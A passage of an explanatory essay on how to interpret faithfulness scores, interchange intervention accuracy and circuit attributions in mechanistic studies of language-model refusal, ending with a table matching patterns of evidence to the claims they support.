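| Expected error of the worst intervention | 3.0% |
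| Error in the worst case | 100% |

Beckers and colleagues do not insist on judging an abstraction by its worst case. They point out that an abstraction is often useful because it excludes rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, covers only gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who plans to warm a room to 70°F can ignore the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though the average temperature might still be 70°F.

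Refusal is different because the rare cases are often the ones that matter. A developer might want to claim that every refusal of a harmful request depends on z, and so monitor z to detect when refusal is about to fail. People who want harmful answers look for unusual requests on which the model behaves differently, and they reuse any that work. Such requests may make up one in a thousand of the test set but most of the harmful traffic a month later. A test-set average doesn't carry over to that traffic, but a bound on the worst case would.

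Sampling can't establish such a bound for all possible requests. If the account is wrong about one request in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those requests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses an example in which a circuit must match its model on every Boolean input, but no one can list every request to a chat model.

A more realistic aim is to report the score for the worst group and the worst direction of swap, with enough tests of each. If 300 independent swaps in one group produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that group's failure rate is about 1 per cent. A deliberate search for failures can test the claim further, but finding none supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough.

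Even a perfect score on every input would leave some interventions untested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) distinguishes interchange abstraction from the stronger constructive abstraction, because interchange covers only values that the network produces on some input. An account that passes every swap may therefore fail under strong steering, which can push activations outside that range. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find alignment maps, treats a high IIA as support for the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs, but not as enough by itself to establish an exact abstraction.

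### Shares of an effect do not have to add up

A faithfulness score or a mediated share also looks like a part of a whole, which makes it tempting to add the shares of different components. Suppose that components a and b both carry a refusal signal. Let m₀ be the output with both corrupted, mₐ with only a clean, m_b with only b clean, and m_ab with both clean. The total effect is T = m_ab − m₀, and the interaction is

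I = m_ab − mₐ − m_b + m₀.

The two components' shares add up to 1 − I/T if one restores each separately in the corrupted run, and to 1 + I/T if one corrupts each separately in the clean run. Both totals are 100 per cent only if the interaction, I, is zero.

Whether two components interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the refusal log-odds are −4 with both components corrupted, −1 with either one clean and 2 with both clean. Each clean component adds 3 to the log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The corresponding probabilities of a refusal opening are 1.8, 26.9 and 88.1 per cent, so there is an interaction on the probability scale, where having both clean adds 86.3 percentage points and the separate effects sum to only 50.2.

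| Output measure | Share recovered by restoring one component | Share lost by corrupting one component |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal log-odds | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of a refusal opening | 29% | 71% |

Three papers could therefore attribute 29, 50 and 71 per cent of refusal to the same component and all be right. On the probability scale, the two components' shares add up to 58 per cent after restoration and 142 per cent after corruption. The total can fall below 100 per cent even when no third component is missing, and can exceed it without anyone having made a mistake.

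Sometimes the shares nearly add up, as they did in the sycophancy experiment, but this has to be checked in each case. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when such interventions combine additively. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on several variables at once for a related reason, because intervening on one variable at a time may not distinguish two causal models whose variables act together.

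### Why 75 per cent faithfulness is not three quarters of an explanation

A faithfulness score (F) measures how much of a difference in output is recovered, not how much of the computation is explained. In the earlier chain of ten links, a circuit with nine of them would still score zero. Restoring a layer's whole state gives a perfect score, like the trivial model for addition, because it recovers everything that passes through the layer, but it doesn't show how the model computes the refusal.

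*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* explains the difference using two levels of analysis. The computational level concerns which outputs a system produces for which inputs, and the algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses to produce them. F compares outputs. The researchers consider a close match in outputs necessary for a match at the algorithmic level, but two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps.

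A behaviour may also have more than one valid explanation, so a score of 75 per cent doesn't show that a circuit is three quarters of the only one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that different explanations of the same behaviour can meet the field's own criteria. It examines circuits produced by different but defensible choices of method, and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable. If two such circuits both scored 75 per cent, each could be missing a different quarter. The paper also cites evidence that researchers can inflate two common scores without changing either the model's predictions or the explanation.

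A circuit that falls only slightly short on F may still leave out something important for safety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, requires an explanation to be faithful, simple enough to inspect, and useful beyond the examples on which researchers found it, but warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. Suppose the refusal of 2 per cent of harmful requests depended entirely on a part outside the circuit, and the refusal of the rest did not depend on it at all. Leaving that part out would lower F by only about two points.

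### Does a partial account explain anything?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what an incomplete account can explain. Joshi and colleagues trace the field's idea of a mechanistic explanation partly to the philosopher James Woodward. On his interventionist view, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A generalisation can do this if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions, even a limited one. Hooke's law, for example, explains how hard a spring pulls back, although it fails when the spring is stretched too far.

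By this standard, "z carries Refuse" can explain refusals of direct questions even if it is false of stories. An accuracy of 75 per cent is not enough by itself, because it doesn't specify the range of requests for which the claim holds. Groups of requests found from the pattern of failures do specify that range, if tests on new requests confirm the groups.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends a more demanding mechanist view, on which explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. A description that leaves some of this out is a mechanism sketch, which can be true and useful but doesn't explain what it omits. The chain from Harmful to Refuse to Opening is a sketch if nobody knows which components compute each variable, and a list of 699 connections is a sketch if nobody knows what information they carry.

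One can object that every description leaves something out. A mechanist can reply that an explanation needs only the details that make a difference to the phenomenon, not every weight in the network. It isn't always clear which details those are. Suppose a backup head causes refusal only after a researcher has ablated another head. An interventionist who restricts the claim to the intact model can leave the backup out, but a mechanist has a reason to include it because it is part of how the system is organised. The completeness criterion reflects the mechanist's stricter view.

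On an instrumental view, neither standard matters if the account serves its purpose. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, who recommend choosing measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal, and judging methods by their performance on those tasks. If steering along a direction made a model refuse more harmful requests and no more harmless ones, a developer could use the steering without knowing whether the model has a refusal variable there.

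Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and steering vectors and classifiers that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. An instrumentalist could answer that one should then test the method under those other conditions. That is a good answer when the conditions are known, but a weak one for refusal, because the requests that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of yet. A well-tested account of the mechanism at least gives some reason to expect a particular result on a new kind of request.

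### When the wording is stronger than the evidence

The three views can all be consistent with the same experimental results. Problems arise when a study provides evidence of control but readers take its wording as a literal description of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, and illustrate it with refusal.

The two lower rungs, association and intervention, match the earlier distinction between decoding refusal and controlling it. The top rung covers counterfactual claims about a particular case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a request it answered. Even a correct claim of this kind does not extend to other requests without a structural model.

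Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models to see how often the wording exceeds the evidence. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Typical cases used a word like "encodes" for the result of an intervention, or described one circuit as "the" circuit. The proportion depends on how one interprets such verbs, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be conventions of the field. They don't conclude that the underlying findings are unreliable.

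How precise an account must be also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier works even if the recovered coordinates are mixtures of the true ones, and that steering may need only the right group of dimensions. Editing one piece of knowledge, however, requires the individual elements. So an account too coarse for one purpose can be good enough for another, provided its wording matches what the researchers tested.

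The table below lists common patterns of results and the strongest claim each supports, assuming that the labels are reliable and the intervention leaves the model otherwise working.

| Pattern of results | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation lowers the refusal rate, with no other test | On these requests, replacing the component's value in this way lowers the refusal rate by this much. | The component carries the decision to refuse. |
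| Ablation stops refusals of harmful requests, and steering causes refusals of harmless ones | Under these conditions, intervening on this direction can switch refusal off and on. | The model has one refusal variable, and this direction carries it. |
| High F, but low completeness | With the rest of the model corrupted in this way, the circuit reproduces most of the refusal signal, but it leaves out parts that matter when some of its own are missing. | This is the model's refusal circuit. |
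| IIA of 75 per cent, clearly above the score for no effect, with no known pattern in the failures | The component affects refusal, and the high-level model predicts some of its effects. | The high-level model is three quarters right. |
| IIA of 75 per cent, with failures confined to a group that researchers can recognise in new requests | The high-level model holds outside this group, and something it omits matters within it. | The high-level model holds for most requests, so the exceptions are unimportant. |
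| High IIA on a narrow set of prompts | For requests of this kind, swapping the component has the effect that the high-level model predicts. | The model computes Refuse here. |
| High IIA on held-out topics, wordings and languages, with the relevant controls | Over this range of requests, the component plays the role of Refuse to a good approximation on average. | Every refusal depends on this component, and no other account fits. |
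| High IIA in every group tested, including groups chosen to find failures | In each of these groups, the failure rate is probably below the stated limit. | The account holds for every harmful request. |
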